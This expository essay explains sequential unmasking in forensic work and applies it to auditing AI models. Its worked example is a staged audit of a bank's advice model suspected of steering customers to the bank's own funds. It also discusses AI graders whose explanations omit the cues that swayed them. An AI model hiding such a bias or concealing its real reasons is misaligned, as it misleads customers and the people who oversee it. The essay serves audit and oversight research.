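Sequential unmasking gives an examiner information in stages. In its best-known form, linear sequential unmasking, the examiner studies the evidence itself before learning about the suspect. *Biased and Biasing* connects this method with the case of Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer whose fingerprint the FBI wrongly matched to one from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error. An examiner who looks back and forth between two prints can start to see details of the clear one in the smudged one. The FBI laboratory adopted a more linear approach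 partly in response.

An expanded version of the method covers all kinds of expert judgement. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts receive only information relevant to their task, and always begin with the evidence. A handwriting expert, for example, studies the disputed letter before seeing the suspect's writing. Experts then receive the remaining information in an order based on how strongly it could bias them, how objective it is and how relevant it is.

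*Operation makalu air crash* applies these criteria to identifying crash victims by their teeth. Photographs come before dental charts because they are more objective, and records of fillings come before a history of gum disease because they are more relevant. The criteria can conflict because the most relevant fact may also be the most suggestive.

#### An AI audit in stages

Suppose a bank has trained a model to give financial advice and suspects that it steers customers towards the bank's own funds. If the auditor hears this at the start, it may look for nothing else. If it never hears it, it may miss the fault altogether. It also needs the training data at some point, since in Anthropic's 2025 auditing game only the teams with that data succeeded. The bank could run the audit as follows:

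1. Before the audit, a person who will not take part in it lists what the auditor will learn and when. The training data come before the suspicion, because they are more objective and less suggestive.
2. The auditor questions the model without either. It records each finding with the supporting transcripts and its confidence, and a program saves a copy that the auditor can't change.
3. The auditor receives the training data, searches them and questions the model again. For every finding that it adds, drops or revises, it logs the old version, the new one and the document or transcript that prompted the change.
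4. The auditor learns what the bank suspects. It tests the suspicion directly, along with at least one innocent explanation, such as the bank's funds having lower fees. It logs its changes in the same way.
5. Whoever reads the report checks at which stage each finding first appeared. A preference for the bank's funds that the auditor found in step 2 is independent of the bank's suspicion. If it appeared only in step 4, another auditor that doesn't know the suspicion should examine the transcripts, mixed with some from a model without the fault.

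If the auditor is an AI, the bank can also measure how the suspicion affects its findings. The bank could save the auditor's session after step 3, start 40 copies from that point, and tell half of them the real suspicion and half a false one, such as that the model favours risky shares. If 16 of 20 copies confirm the real suspicion and 15 of 20 confirm the false one, the confirmations of the real suspicion are very weak evidence. If only 1 of 20 copies confirms the false suspicion, they are much stronger evidence.

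The log in steps 3 and 4 may not show everything that influenced the auditor, because AI graders' explanations often omit the cue that swayed them. The saved copy from step 2 doesn't have this weakness, because the auditor wrote that copy before it could have known about the suspicion.

#### Tests of recording the evidence first

Information may help less when it comes after a first look at the evidence. In one experiment, reported by Castillo and colleagues, nine radiologists examined 64 chest and abdominal X-rays of children. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their accuracy was 0.745 when they got the patient's history before viewing the image, 0.693 when they got it afterwards and 0.675 without it. Giving them the history late therefore kept only about a quarter of its benefit, and even that could be due to chance. The history may have helped mainly by showing the radiologists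 where to look. This is a reason to have an AI auditor question the model again after each disclosure, and not just reconsider its notes.

The closest test with AI graders is *Evidence Lock Before Commitment* (Singh, 2026), which covers 24,000 judgements by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The graders chose the better of two answers. In one version, a grader listed its evidence and gave its verdict in a single reply. In another, it listed only the evidence, and a second call to the model gave a verdict based on that list alone. Splitting the task lowered agreement with human preferences by 4 to 6 percentage points. It also made verdicts depend more on which answer came first, raising the rate of inconsistent choices by 8 to 10 points.

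That procedure differs from sequential unmasking because the second call could no longer see the answers, whereas a forensic examiner can still look at the smudged print after seeing the suspect's. Asking for evidence and a verdict in one reply gave results close to those of ordinary grading, so the loss probably came from taking the answers away. Singh concludes that a saved record can help people check a verdict later but shouldn't replace the answers when the grader decides.

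Writing something down before judging may make a grader less accurate even when the writing doesn't replace the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, asking a grader to restate the source before judging summaries of long documents lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665. Restating the rubric instead lowered it slightly further, so the extra writing may have caused the drop regardless of its content. Neither experiment revealed a label after the first verdict, so neither measured the protection from bias that sequential unmasking should provide. A direct test would give graders a false label at the start, after they record a first verdict, or not at all, and would keep the full evidence available throughout.
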